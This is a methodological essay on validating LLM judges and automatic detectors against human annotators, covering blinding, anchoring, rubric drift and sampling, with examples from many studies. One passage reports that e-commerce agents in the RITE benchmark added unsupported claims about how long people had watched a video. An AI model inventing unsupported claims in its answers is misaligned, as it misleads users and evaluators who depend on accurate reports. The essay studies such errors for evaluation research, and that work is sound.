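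*RITE* tests whether e-commerce agents recover when an external service returns a plausible but wrong value. Each run gets two automatic labels. "Result" is an LLM judge's verdict on whether the final answer solved the user's task. "Noticed" records whether the agent spotted a problem and then acted on it. Six university participants labelled 100 runs, three per run, before seeing either automatic label. Their majority vote matched the Result label on 76 runs (kappa 0.32) and the Noticed label on 87 (kappa 0.74).

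The acceptance rates of 84% for Result and 89% for Noticed come from the second stage. They aren't directly comparable with the blind figures, because they count 300 individual responses, while the blind figures count majority votes on 100 runs. However, individual blind agreement can be estimated from the published figures. All three participants gave the same Result label on 80 runs and split two to one on the other 20. Depending on which label the judge gave in those splits, between 208 and 248 of the 300 individual blind labels matched the judge's, or 69% to 83%. After the reveal, participants agreed with the judge in 252 responses. They therefore accepted its label 1 to 15 percentage points more often than they had chosen it themselves. For Noticed, a similar estimate based on the reported kappa among the participants puts individual blind agreement at about 76% to 85%, compared with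 89% after the reveal.

The gap is far wider in a benchmark built from business school cases. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to score answers against an automatically generated checklist based on the instructor's solution. To validate the scores, three people experienced in grading business school work each wrote their own checklist and graded the answer with it. They saw the automated checklist, the judge's score and its reasoning only after they had graded the answer. The results cover ten answers that all three people graded.

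The blind human scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the judge's scores, and 40% were within 10 percentage points of the judge's score for the same answer. When two people graded the same answer, their scores were that close 46.7% of the time. With ten answers and three graders, these percentages correspond to 12 and 14 pairs out of 30, so the study gives only a rough comparison between the judge and another human grader. After seeing the judge's scores, the graders rated 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. In 74% of comparisons, they preferred the judge's score to their own or considered the two equivalent.

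The 40% and 96% figures are compatible even if no grader changed their mind. A grader who gave an answer 55% can still find a score of 75% acceptable, especially when grading is this subjective. The response options also made approval easy, since "acceptable" and "mainly acceptable" both counted as approval and the only other option was "unacceptable". The only score a grader rejected was for an answer that the three graders had themselves given scores ranging from 0% to 100%.

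The 96% is the share of scores that graders would let stand, which is useful if a person will sign off every score. If the tool is to replace human graders, the 40% is more relevant, because it compares the tool's scores with those that people give unprompted. Approval can also hide a consistent bias. The judge's scores were on average 6.4 points higher than the graders' own, yet the graders approved nearly all of them. Patel and colleagues claim only that the automated scores follow expert judgement closely enough to compare models and track progress.

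### When a revealed reason changes someone's answer

People can have good reason to change their answer after reading a tool's rationale. The disagreements over Result in *RITE* nearly all ran in one direction, as these counts, worked out from its reported totals, show:

| | Participants: solved | Participants: not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: solved | 67 | 2 | 69 |
| Judge: not solved | 22 | 9 | 31 |
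| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

The judge's prompt required evidence for every claim that mattered to the task, while participants only had to say whether the answer solved the task. According to *RITE*, participants sometimes accepted an answer that was broadly responsive but did not meet the judge's stricter standard.

Some of the 22 answers may also have contained errors that the participants missed. In other runs, agents added unsupported claims about how long people had watched a video. Participants shown such a claim in the rationale could click "agree" for different reasons. One might look for the evidence, fail to find it, and so correct a real mistake. Another might have noticed the unsupported claim the first time, thought it unimportant, and then deferred to the judge. A third might have adopted the judge's stricter standard after learning of it.

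Participants may have had little time to spot such errors. The recruitment notice described a task of about 50 minutes, and each person labelled 50 runs, which allows about a minute to read each run and complete both stages. People working at that speed will miss things that a rationale could help them notice, but they also have little time to check whether the rationale is right.

In the parsing experiment described earlier, another student ranked the competing labels without knowing where they came from, so Berzak and colleagues could tell better labels from borrowed ones. Neither *RITE* nor Patel and colleagues included a blind ranking like this, so their figures don't show how many of the accepted verdicts were right.

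Seeing the judge's reasoning for one answer can also influence how annotators label later ones. Before starting, each of the business school graders completed a practice assignment with all the steps, which showed them an automated checklist and the judge's reasoning. Every further assignment showed them another example. They did not know the judge's score for the answer they were grading, but they had some idea of how it graded. *RITE* does not make clear whether participants finished all their blind labels before the first reveal.

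### Labels that are already filled in

In some studies, annotators start from the tool's labels and change the ones they think are wrong. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), Langner, Eliasz and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-V3 label Polish texts with a yes or no for each of 24 emotions and other qualities, such as "joyful", "ironic" and "trustworthy". Two annotators checked its labels on 40 texts. They agreed with the model, and with each other, 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers then hid the model's labels and asked the annotators to label independently. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to visible labels for another 160 texts.

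This is weak evidence that visible labels do no harm. Langner and colleagues do not report how far agreement fell or how many texts the annotators labelled blind. Before labelling blind, the annotators had reviewed 960 of the model's yes-or-no labels, probably enough to learn how readily it labels a text surprising or sad. Even a small fall in agreement can matter. If agreement had dropped from 80% with visible labels to 76% without them, for example, the visible labels would have been removing a sixth of the disagreements.

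The paper's main agreement scores apparently come mostly from the procedure in which annotators could see the model's labels. The scores measure positive specific agreement, which is twice the number of items both sides labeled "yes", divided by the total number of "yes" labels the two sides gave. The annotators scored 0.82 and 0.80 against the model, but only 0.79 against each other. Two people editing the same set of labels could easily produce this pattern, since each would keep some labels that the other changed. But the pattern could also arise without any anchoring if the model's labels tended to fall between two differing human opinions. This is more plausible because the model's labels were the majority vote of three runs.

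In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) tested simple programs that detect how AI agents respond to wrong results from a tool. The agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that was sometimes wrong. One author reviewed 90 runs with the detectors' labels visible, and could confirm all of a run's labels in a single step instead of answering each question separately. The author did this for 67 of the runs.

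Two other annotators later labelled 40 randomly chosen runs without seeing the detectors' labels or the author's. The table shows how often each person agreed with the detectors, excluding runs that could not be compared.

| Question | Author, labels visible | First blind annotator | Second blind annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the final answer correct? | 67 of 67 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Did the agent recover from the wrong result? | 19 of 19 | 17 of 20 | 17 of 18 |
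| Did the wrong result matter to the answer? | 18 of 18 | 18 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Did the agent check the calculator's result? | 67 of 81 (83%) | 31 of 40 (78%) | 27 of 40 (68%) |

The author's perfect agreement with the detector on correct answers comes entirely from the 67 one-step confirmations. This would be poor evidence on its own, but the blind annotators also agreed with the detector on every run. A program that compares a number with a known answer leaves little to interpret.

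Whether an agent checked the calculator is much harder to judge. The detector counts a check whenever the agent repeats an earlier calculation. The author disagreed with it on 14 runs, and in 12 of these the detector had counted a repeated calculation that was not a real check, for instance because the agent was stuck in a loop. Kappa with the detector was 0.29 for the author, and 0.28 and −0.18 for the blind annotators. A negative kappa means that agreement was lower than chance would predict. The blind annotators did little better with each other, agreeing on 30 of 40 runs with a kappa of 0.29.

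The number of agreements on this question, 67, equals the number of one-step confirmations. This suggests that the author confirmed everything in one step when they had no objection, and disagreed with the detector on all 14 comparable runs that they answered separately. If so, the 83% measures how often the author saw no reason to object, not how often they would have chosen the same label on a blank form.

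Visible labels are one of several possible reasons the author and the blind annotators differed. The author chose runs to review partly because the detectors had flagged them, and so probably saw more difficult ones. Adeniji and colleagues also improved the recovery detector after the first review, then tested it on the runs that had prompted the changes, so they treat its perfect score as an upper bound. They did not revise the checking detector.

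### Questions that resemble the tool's rule

Annotators can learn part of a tool's rule from the question they are asked. The Noticed question in *RITE* asked whether the agent had explicitly noticed an anomaly and then used a service to verify it, which is close to the rule behind the automatic label. The Result question left out the judge's requirement for evidence. This difference in wording may explain why kappa was 0.74 for Noticed and only 0.32 for Result, but the two figures alone don't establish that.

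The two questions also differ in other ways, however. Noticing and verifying an anomaly leave visible traces in the record of a run, whereas judging whether an answer solves a task takes more interpretation. Participants and the automatic rule each marked a little under half the runs as Noticed, but participants marked 89 of 100 as solved, and such lopsided labels tend to lower kappa. The two questions were closer in percentage agreement, at 87% and 76%. To isolate the effect of wording, *RITE* would have needed a second group of participants who saw the judge's full standard when answering the Result question.

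A single condition in a definition can change a tool's apparent performance. Adeniji and colleagues used the term "quiet replacement" for cases where an agent replaces the calculator's wrong result with the right one without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. Their blind annotators looked for this in 60 events, half of which the detector had flagged. The first annotator's labels imply that the detector catches 50% of quiet replacements. But in 8 of the 10 cases it seemed to miss, the agent had repeated the same calculation, which the definition rules out. If those 8 are not counted as misses, the estimate rises to 83%.

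The second annotator had labelled all eight the way the detector did. If someone had reminded the first annotator about repeated calculations, measured agreement would probably have risen with no change to the detector. It is hard to say whether such a reminder would only clarify the construct or also reveal how the tool works, because the same condition appears in both the definition and the detector's rule.

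Patel and colleagues gave their graders much more freedom, letting each one decide what deserved credit. The graders' checklists averaged 10.7 criteria, and two people's lists for the same question differed in length by 3.6 on average. The graders therefore disagreed with the judge partly about what a good answer should contain and partly about whether a given answer contained it. A shared rubric removes most of the first kind of disagreement, so agreement should be higher in a study that uses one, even if its judge is no better.

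### Easy and difficult outputs

Agreement also depends heavily on which outputs the annotators see. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models treat countries even-handedly. Each model received two versions of a conflict scenario that differed only in which country was the aggressor. An LLM judge then scored how unevenly the two responses treated the countries on five dimensions, such as loaded language and assignment of responsibility. Claude Opus 4.5 was the main judge, and GLM-4.7 was the second.

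Abboud and colleagues picked 50 pairs of responses, half at random and half for especially strong disagreement. Two annotators scored the pairs without seeing either judge's assessment. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalizes small differences less than large ones.

| Comparison | All 50 pairs | Random half |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 0.75 | 0.81 |
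| Claude Opus 4.5 with the annotators | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.7 with the annotators | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The annotators were blind to the verdicts on both halves, yet adding the difficult pairs to the random ones halved GLM-4.7's kappa. The two judges performed about equally well on the random pairs and differed only on the difficult ones. The random half is a better guide to the judges' usual performance, though 25 pairs is a small sample.

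Differences in how hard the outputs are to judge can easily hide or imitate an effect of blinding. If one study used mostly clear outputs and annotators who knew how the tool worked, and another used doubtful outputs and annotators who didn't, the difference in agreement between the studies would be weak evidence about the effect of that knowledge. Since knowing how the tool works mainly affects judgments of doubtful outputs, a study of this effect should include them and report results for clear and doubtful outputs separately.

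### When the annotators are authors

Authors who label outputs usually know how their tool works, even if its verdicts are hidden from them. In the study by Adeniji and colleagues, the author who reviewed runs was checking detectors from the team's own pipeline. Authors also labelled outputs for *CompOrca* and *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*.

Errors in a tool sometimes support a paper's argument, which gives its authors a reason to find them. Adeniji and colleagues argue that automatic labels can misrepresent what an agent did, so finding many errors would have strengthened their case. The author who reviewed the runs nevertheless disagreed with the checking detector on only 17% of them, while the blind annotators disagreed with it on 23% and 33%. These figures give no sign that the author exaggerated the detector's faults, but they can't rule it out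 because the author and the annotators labelled different selections of runs.

A better comparison would have authors and outsiders label the same outputs, as the author and the volunteer did for *CompOrca*. Unlike the *CompOrca* volunteer, the outsiders would have to work without the author's coding rules.

Annotators from outside the research team may have less at stake than an author, but they are not blinded if the researchers show them the judge's instructions or reasoning.

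### What ten papers hid from their annotators

The following table compares ten papers from this and earlier sections. They are a small sample and not a survey, so they can't show how common each practice is. "Workings" includes an LLM judge's prompt and criteria.

| Paper | Who labelled | Verdicts | Workings | Criteria shared with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RITE* | Six university participants | Hidden, then revealed | Not stated for the blind stage | Closely for Noticed, partly for Result |
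| Patel and colleagues | Three experienced graders | Hidden, then revealed | Checklist hidden, then revealed | No, graders wrote their own |
| Adeniji and colleagues, first review | One author | Visible | Presumably known | Same questions |
| Adeniji and colleagues, second review | Two annotators | Hidden | Not stated | Same questions |
| Langner and colleagues | Two annotators | Visible, except in one trial | Not stated | Same label names, without definitions |
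| Abboud and colleagues | Two annotators | Hidden | Not stated in the main text | Same five dimensions |
| *CompOrca* | One author, then a volunteer | Hidden from the author | Author wrote the judge's prompt | Author wrote both sets of rules |
| *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads* | One author | Described as blind | Judge's rubric known | Yes |
| *LongDS-Bench* | Annotators | Hidden | Judge's instructions shown | Yes |
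| *Tiny Moves* | Raters | Hidden | Judge's exact prompt shown | Yes |
| *Beyond the Assistant Turn* | Annotators | Hidden | Judge's criteria shown | Yes |

Most of these papers hid the judge's verdicts from annotators, but only Patel and colleagues clearly withheld its criteria until annotators had given their own scores. Several others deliberately showed annotators the criteria. If a paper does not state what annotators knew about how the judge works, someone may have explained it to them during training without recording it. Readers then can't tell whether the paper measured agreement with annotators who knew how the judge works or with annotators who didn't.

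None of the five validation studies in this section randomly chose which annotators were told how the tool works. Their results therefore can't show how much of the agreement between annotators and the tool, if any, comes from annotators knowing how it works.

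## What to tell annotators and what to withhold

What annotators need to know depends on what the researchers want to claim about the tool. If the claim is that it matches people's judgments, the labels need to be based on people's ordinary understanding of the construct, but if the claim is that it applies a particular definition correctly, the annotators need to know that definition. Annotators don't need to know how the tool works in either case.

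### Two claims about a tool

*Seeing vs. Believing* (2026) recruited annotators to compare AI models with people on images of counter-intuitive scenes. Anyone with an elementary education and basic common knowledge could take part. The researchers gave them no professional annotation training so that their answers would reflect "natural human intuition". Annotators took 3.7 seconds per question on average, which is enough time to glance at a picture but not to read a long reply.

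*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) needed the second kind. Its classifier uses fixed rules to apply a rubric to records of AI agents' work and label what went wrong. An annotator who had not helped develop the classifier or seen its verdicts wrote down the label the rubric required, or abstained if the record was insufficient. The classifier matched 24 of the 27 labels in the final comparison, and its three errors were all problems it had missed. This is evidence that the classifier follows the rubric, but not that other people would find the rubric's categories sensible.

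### When the judge's prompt is also the rubric

An LLM judge's prompt is harder to withhold than a phrase list, because it usually contains the definition that annotators may need.

Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between The Lines*, give the main argument for sharing the rubric with annotators. They built a simulated witness for lawyers to practise questioning, and used an LLM judge to score its answers. To validate the judge, they scored answers themselves without seeing its scores but using the same definitions, so that any disagreement would reflect how each side had applied the rubric rather than different ideas of the task.

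Annotators and a judge can disagree even when they share definitions, so a study that shares them can still reveal a poor judge. Vetticaden and colleagues found agreement of only 0.16, on a variant of kappa, between the judge and the annotators on whether the witness stayed focused, and they did not use that measure of focus as evidence. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* compared three LLM judges with annotators who had the same criteria. On a difficult set of items, the best judge matched the annotators on 87% of yes-or-no labels and the worst on 67%. When there were eight labels to choose from, even the best judge matched only 58.5%.

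Low agreement of this kind can mean that the judge misapplied the definition, or that the definition is vague enough for two careful readers to apply it differently. Agreement among the annotators would help distinguish these explanations, but *Beyond the Assistant Turn* did not calculate it.

The argument against showing annotators the judge's prompt is that doing so hides errors in its definitions. Suppose the prompt says that referring the user to a professional is not a refusal. In a sample of 200 replies, 20 refer the user to a professional and give no other help, and ordinary readers would count 16 of these 20 as refusals. Annotators who follow the prompt agree with the judge on all 20, while annotators who have never seen it disagree on 16, which lowers overall agreement by 8 percentage points. The full agreement in the first group correctly shows that the judge follows its definition,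 but it does not show that the definition is odd.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* shows that annotators can expose a program's mistakes when researchers don't tell them how to judge hard cases. Three annotators compared pairs of sentences without knowing which one a program had edited or how. They decided only whether the second sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. Some edits were supposed to lengthen a sentence without changing its claim, but in one batch of 46, the majority saw a changed claim in 67%. The program had been adding phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. After the researchers filtered these out, the figure fell to 11%.

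The annotators still disagreed about edits that only described something more precisely. One of them saw a changed claim in 32 of the 46 new pairs, while the other two almost never did. The researchers realised that their written rules did not cover this case. If they had told the annotators beforehand that longer sentences make the same claim, agreement would probably have risen and both problems would have stayed hidden.

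Researchers should therefore share the definition if they want to know whether the judge applies it, and withhold it if they want to know whether the judge matches ordinary judgement. They need two sets of labels to support both claims.

### Separating the definition from the cues

Even annotators who need the definition of a construct do not need the judge's whole prompt, which often mixes that definition with advice on recognising the construct. Researchers can separate the two by asking whether each line would still belong if a different tool, or a person, did the labelling. For example, "A refusal withholds what the user asked for" would still belong, but "Look for an apology in the first sentence" would not.

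The table below sorts an invented prompt for an LLM judge that detects refusals.

| Line in the prompt | What it is | Annotators using ordinary judgement | Annotators applying the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply is a refusal if it withholds what the user asked for. | Definition | Withhold | Share |
| Referring the user to a professional instead of answering counts as a refusal. | Definition, borderline case | Withhold | Share |
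| Refusals often contain phrases such as "I can't help with that". | Detection cue | Withhold | Withhold |
| Answer "refusal" only if you are at least 80% sure. | Threshold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Example: a reply that apologises and then gives full repair instructions is not a refusal. | Worked example | Withhold | Withhold, and write new examples if needed |

Thresholds are the hardest lines to sort because some are part of the definition. If researchers count a reply with fewer than half of the requested steps as a refusal, annotators need to know that. The 80% rule only controls what the judge does when its confidence is low, so it is not part of the definition. A useful test is whether the researchers would mention the threshold when explaining to readers what they mean by "refusal".

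The phrase-search detector has the opposite problem, because its code contains only cues. Researchers withhold the phrases and any minimum reply length from annotators, and then have to write a definition of refusal from scratch. If possible, someone who has not seen the phrase list should write the definition. Someone who has might define a refusal as a reply in which the model says it cannot help, which would build the detector's rule into the definition.

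Vetticaden and colleagues came close to this split. Their template separated definitions from clarifications and worked examples, and the annotation sheets contained the definitions. But the annotators were the authors, who presumably knew the rest of the prompt. The definitions also included sample phrases, such as "yes, I dropped the ball" for a witness who fully accepts blame. The researchers told the judge not to match these phrases literally, but a human reader might still look for them. Researchers therefore need to check each line of a definition, even when the prompt keeps definitions in a separate block.

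If annotators cannot apply a definition without the judge's examples, the definition is incomplete. The researchers should improve it, give the new version to both the judge and the annotators, and run the judge again.

### Can people set aside what they know?

Some annotators already know how the tool works, often because they built it. The obvious remedy is to ask them to ignore what they know. The following studies test whether people can disregard other kinds of information, though none of the participants labelled outputs or knew how an evaluation tool worked.

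When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, courts rely on instructions to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not effectively remove its influence.

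*Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence* reports that an order to disregard evidence can strengthen its effect, but that jurors sometimes try so hard to ignore it that they favour the defendant. Annotators who are told how the tool works and asked to ignore it could make either mistake. They may find it easier to comply than jurors do, because a juror may believe that an inadmissible confession is true and feel that ignoring it would be unjust.

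Warnings also do little to prevent anchoring. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) reports five experiments. In the first, students drew what they thought was a random number, which was always 1,930, and then estimated how many countries belong to the United Nations. They gave higher estimates than students who had drawn no number. Wilson and colleagues concluded from the five experiments that people find anchoring difficult to avoid even when forewarned.

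Their explanation applies to informed annotators. To correct a bias, people must know that it has occurred, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their answers to do so. An annotator who has read the phrase list may know about the risk of bias and want to avoid it. But when a borderline reply seems like a refusal, the annotator cannot tell whether it would have seemed like one without the list, so they do not know how much to correct.

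Economists call a closely related problem the curse of knowledge. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber reported in 1989 that better-informed people could not fully ignore what they knew when predicting the judgements of less-informed people. An annotator who knows how the tool works has the same task when trying to label as if they didn't.

The evidence on anchoring calls for some caution. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a replication of a 2008 study on whether numbers that people merely happen to see affect their judgments. The replication was much larger than the original and found no effect. It did not test warnings, but it suggests that irrelevant numbers may influence people less than early experiments implied. A tool's rule may be harder to ignore because it is relevant to the annotator's task.

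Knowing the subject well seems to help more than a warning. Wilson and colleagues found that knowledgeable people were less susceptible to anchoring. *What have I just done?* describes a German study from when the euro replaced the mark. Before the change, anchors influenced people's price estimates more in euros than in marks, and several months afterwards the pattern had reversed. People who knew typical prices presumably had their own answer to rely on. Annotators who have practised applying the definition may have one too, although it may not be firm when an output is doubtful.

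Withholding how the tool works is therefore much safer than asking annotators to forget it. Instructions have also worked poorly in observation research, where telling observers to expect random checks did not noticeably prevent their agreement from falling.

### Instructions for naive annotators

Instructions for naive annotators can be very short. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested whether rewording a question really changes how well AI models answer it, or only seems to because the scoring is too rigid. Three undergraduates compared the models' answers with the correct ones and entered 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong or ambiguous one. The researchers told them the work would appear in a paper but withheld the paper's topic "to minimize potential bias".

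The LLM judge's prompt was longer than the students' instructions, and one version told the judge to ignore any explanation and consider only the final answer, which the students' instructions did not mention. Kappa between the judge and the students' majority labels was still 0.92 overall, though only 0.67 for questions about stories, where a correct answer can take many forms. Hua and colleagues did not test the effect of withholding the topic, since all three students worked under the same conditions.

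For the refusal detector, instructions to annotators who use ordinary judgement might read as follows.

| Instruction | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| "Each row shows a request to an AI model and the model's reply." | This describes the material without naming the model, whose reputation could create expectations. |
| "Read the whole reply, then decide whether the model refused the request." | The annotator decides what "refused" means. |
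| "Choose 'refused', 'did not refuse' or 'could be either'." | The third option stops annotators from having to guess on doubtful replies. |
| "Judge each reply separately, without aiming for any number of refusals." | Annotators might otherwise adjust their labels to a ratio that seems likely. |
| "Do not discuss the replies, or consult labels from another person or a program." | This keeps the labels independent without describing the detector. |
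| "We will publish research based on your labels, and will explain what it tests once everyone has finished." | Annotators learn that the researchers are withholding something, and for how long. |

For annotators who apply the definition, the researchers would add the two "share" lines from the earlier table after the second instruction.

A well-meant warning can reveal how the tool works. "Don't count a reply as a refusal just because it contains 'I can't help with that'" sounds neutral, but it shows annotators what the detector probably looks for and encourages them to look for false alarms. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reveals less with "Do not consult another annotator's label or any LLM-judge prediction." Annotators learn that an LLM judge exists, but not how it works.

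A default rule can decide many doubtful items. For example, *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) asked annotators to assume that a narrator is reliable unless the text shows unreliable traits. Such a rule belongs in the annotators' instructions if it is part of the definition, but not if the researchers added it to the tool's prompt only to make the tool more cautious.

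### Instructions for informed annotators

Informed annotators need different wording because they already know what the other instructions conceal.

| Instruction | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| "You know how the detector works, and this may affect your labels without your noticing." | People cannot correct a bias that they are unaware of. |
| "Before choosing a label, write down what the user asked for and what the reply provided." | This directs attention to the construct and leaves a note that someone else can check. |
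| "Choose the label that fits your note, whatever you expect the detector to decide." | The annotator has a basis for the label other than the detector's rule. |
| "Do not lean against the detector to make up for what you know." | Annotators might overcorrect, as some jurors do. |
| "Your pay and our assessment of your work do not depend on agreeing with the detector." | This removes one reason to match it, provided that it is true. |
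| "Mark any reply for which the detector's rule came to mind." | Researchers can check whether agreement is higher on the marked replies. |

The last instruction can reveal only the influence that annotators notice, and it may remind them of the rule. The marked replies are also likely to be those with obvious stock phrases, where the detector and ordinary readers may agree anyway. Given the evidence on jurors and anchoring, researchers should still report that these annotators knew how the tool worked.

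### When only the builders seem to have the expertise

Some outputs take specialist knowledge to judge, and the specialists may be the people who built the tool. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the author, an expert in econometrics, scored 50 responses with the LLM judge's scores hidden. Other econometricians also have the understanding of causal claims that the task required. They would need the scoring definition, but not the judge's prompt or the author's expectations.

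Researchers can often hire or train such people. The unreliable-narrator study hired ten people who had or were completing degrees in English literature and had analysed narrators before. The coding tasks in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* required annotators who understood Python and Linux and could follow records of up to 180 turns. Both hired annotators and a separate internal group labelled the whole benchmark.

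Training can also give annotators expertise in the construct. For *MultivationBench* (2026), a benchmark on the motives behind characters' behaviour, a researcher with a psychology background explained the categories to three computer science graduate students. The students practised on examples and received feedback on typical errors during their first 100 items. When annotations are used to validate a tool, whoever gives the feedback should base it on the construct's definition and not know the tool's verdicts.

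Builders can contribute without labelling, for example by writing the definition and answering questions about the subject before labelling starts. If nobody else is qualified, they may have to label, but their familiarity with the system can change the result. Vetticaden and colleagues asked lawyers to compare real testimony with their simulated witness's answers and pick the more plausible. A practising associate preferred the real testimony in 10 of 50 cases, while a senior lawyer who had helped develop legal simulations preferred it in 45 of the same 50.

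The second lawyer knew about systems that generate testimony, not about an evaluation tool, and the two lawyers also differed in seniority. The associate is the better judge of whether ordinary lawyers find the simulation plausible. The second lawyer's answers are more informative for testing the claim that nobody can tell it from real testimony, because they show that someone can.

### Noisier labels

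Annotators who do not know how the tool works may also be less consistent, and random mistakes lower their measured agreement with the tool. Telling them which cues the tool uses would raise agreement, but partly by making them repeat its errors. Collecting more labels and offering a complete set of answers is better.

In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice between LLM judges more than any other change they tested. Offering a complete set of answer options helped nearly as much. A yes-or-no question is incomplete if both answers can be reasonable, and adding "maybe" fixes this if annotators know to choose it in exactly those cases. With complete options, one rating per item worked as well as three ratings without them. Random human mistakes usually affected the choice of judge less than how people and judges picked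 between reasonable answers when forced to give only one.

Short instructions can produce consistent labels when the task is simple. In the study by Hua and colleagues, the three students each labelled 3,600 answers in about six hours, or one every six seconds, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.90. However, they could see the correct answer, and they saw each question 12 times with different model answers. On questions about stories, kappa fell to 0.69. Annotators who must decide for themselves what counts as harmful or deceptive will probably disagree more, and some of that disagreement will reflect differences of opinion, which the researchers should report.

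### Withholding without deceiving

Although the early experiments on observers relied on deception, researchers can keep annotators naive without saying anything false, because annotators only need to lack one piece of information until their labels are final. This answers the remaining objection, that concealment misleads annotators. It would mislead them if the researchers said that no automated tool was involved or invented a false purpose for the study.

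Researchers should still tell annotators anything that could affect their decision to take part, such as disturbing content, the pay and how the labels will be used. *MultivationBench* told its annotators that their responses would contribute to research and an academic publication, and each gave explicit consent. None of this requires researchers to reveal a phrase list or a judge's prompt. If an annotator asks how the tool works, researchers can say they will explain it after labeling ends.

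## How to arrange a blinded validation study

Careful instructions do not prevent bias if a file name reveals the tool's verdict, or if researchers later ask annotators to reconsider only the labels that the tool contradicts. Researchers can prevent much of this by settling questions before they see the verdicts, because they then cannot settle them in the tool's favour.

### Fixing a rubric that keeps changing

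Researchers should finalize the rubric before anyone labels the test outputs. Suppose they compare the labels with a refusal detector's results halfway through and find that most disagreements concern replies that refer the user to a professional. If they then rewrite the rubric to match the detector's results on such replies, agreement will rise even though the detector has not improved.

Fixing a rubric early is difficult because people work out what they want while they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a system that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. The language model's task was to list well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. Five practitioners wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two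 began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

The participants were building the checks that they compared with their own grades, so the study does not show how much naive annotators drift. They also had only 40 minutes at most to use the system. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have stopped the drift, because participants' criteria depended partly on which outputs they saw.

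Researchers can fix this by revising the rubric on one set of outputs and testing the tool on another. Annotators label a batch of development outputs, discuss the hard cases and revise the rubric, then repeat this with new batches until a batch leads to no changes. One participant in the EvalGen study thought everybody should look at 20 examples before choosing criteria, which seems a sensible minimum, although nobody has tested that number. Whoever approves the revisions should not have seen the tool's verdicts. The researchers then freeze the rubric and give it a version number.

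If annotators find a gap in the rubric during the test, they should note it and keep using the frozen version. Afterwards, the researchers can report the gap alongside the results, or revise the rubric and have annotators relabel every test output. Relabelling only the outputs affected by the gap would mix labels based on two versions of the rubric. Having annotators label a reserve of unseen outputs with the revised rubric is better than relabelling, because they may remember their first answers. If the tool is an LLM judge that uses the same rubric, it also has to grade the outputs using the revised version.

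With a frozen rubric, readers know which definition of refusal the agreement figure refers to, which is useful even if the definition later changes. Shankar and colleagues warn that a new model can produce outputs that call for new criteria, so old labels may not be suitable for testing the tool on that model.

Researchers should also decide in advance how much agreement is enough. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* registered a minimum agreement of 0.75 for its human labels before the experiment, so the result could not influence the choice of threshold.

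### Choosing the outputs

Outputs used to build the tool have to stay out of the test. EvalGen, for instance, tries several versions of each check and keeps the one that best matches the user's grades, so agreement on those graded outputs will be high partly because the system selected for it. Near copies cause the same problem, so replies to the same request should all be used for building or all for testing.

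A simple random sample is the easiest to interpret, but it can contain very few cases of interest. If 5% of replies are refusals, 200 random replies will include about ten. Researchers can instead sample a fixed number of replies that the detector flagged and a fixed number that it did not, but they must then reweight the results.

| | Flagged by the detector | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in the collection | 500 | 9,500 |
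| Replies in the sample | 100 | 100 |
| Refusals in the sample, according to annotators | 80 | 4 |
| Estimated refusals in the collection | 400 | 380 |

The detector caught 80 of 84 refusals (95%) in the sample, but an estimated 400 of 780 (51%) in the collection, because each unflagged reply in the sample represents 95 in the collection. Its specificity rises from 83% in the sample to 99% in the collection. Kane, writing about the police drug examinations, calls this verification bias. Sensitivity looks too high and specificity too low when the test's result affects which cases are verified.

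The reweighted figure is also much less certain than it looks. Finding 4 refusals among 100 unflagged replies is compatible with a true rate from about 1.6% to 9.8%. The detector's sensitivity would be 73% at the lower rate and 30% at the higher one. If missed refusals matter, most of the labelling effort should therefore go to the unflagged replies.

Annotators should not know that half of these replies carry a flag. The mix can affect labels even when nobody mentions it. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had two annotators mark uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate. They kept some 2019 papers in a batch used mainly to study recent ones, because how common a category is in a sample can change how readily people apply it. For the same reason, every annotator in a validation study should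 receive the same mix of flagged and unflagged outputs.

### Preparing what annotators see

Even when the verdicts are hidden from annotators, someone who knows them can bias the annotators through the material they prepare. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* (Kahan, Cro and colleagues, 2014) describes a blinded committee that judges patients from summaries written by an unblinded researcher, who may have overstated or understated some symptoms. A developer who picks excerpts from long outputs after seeing the verdicts can introduce the same kind of bias. Annotators should get whole outputs where possible, and otherwise excerpts chosen by a fixed rule or by someone who has not seen the verdicts.

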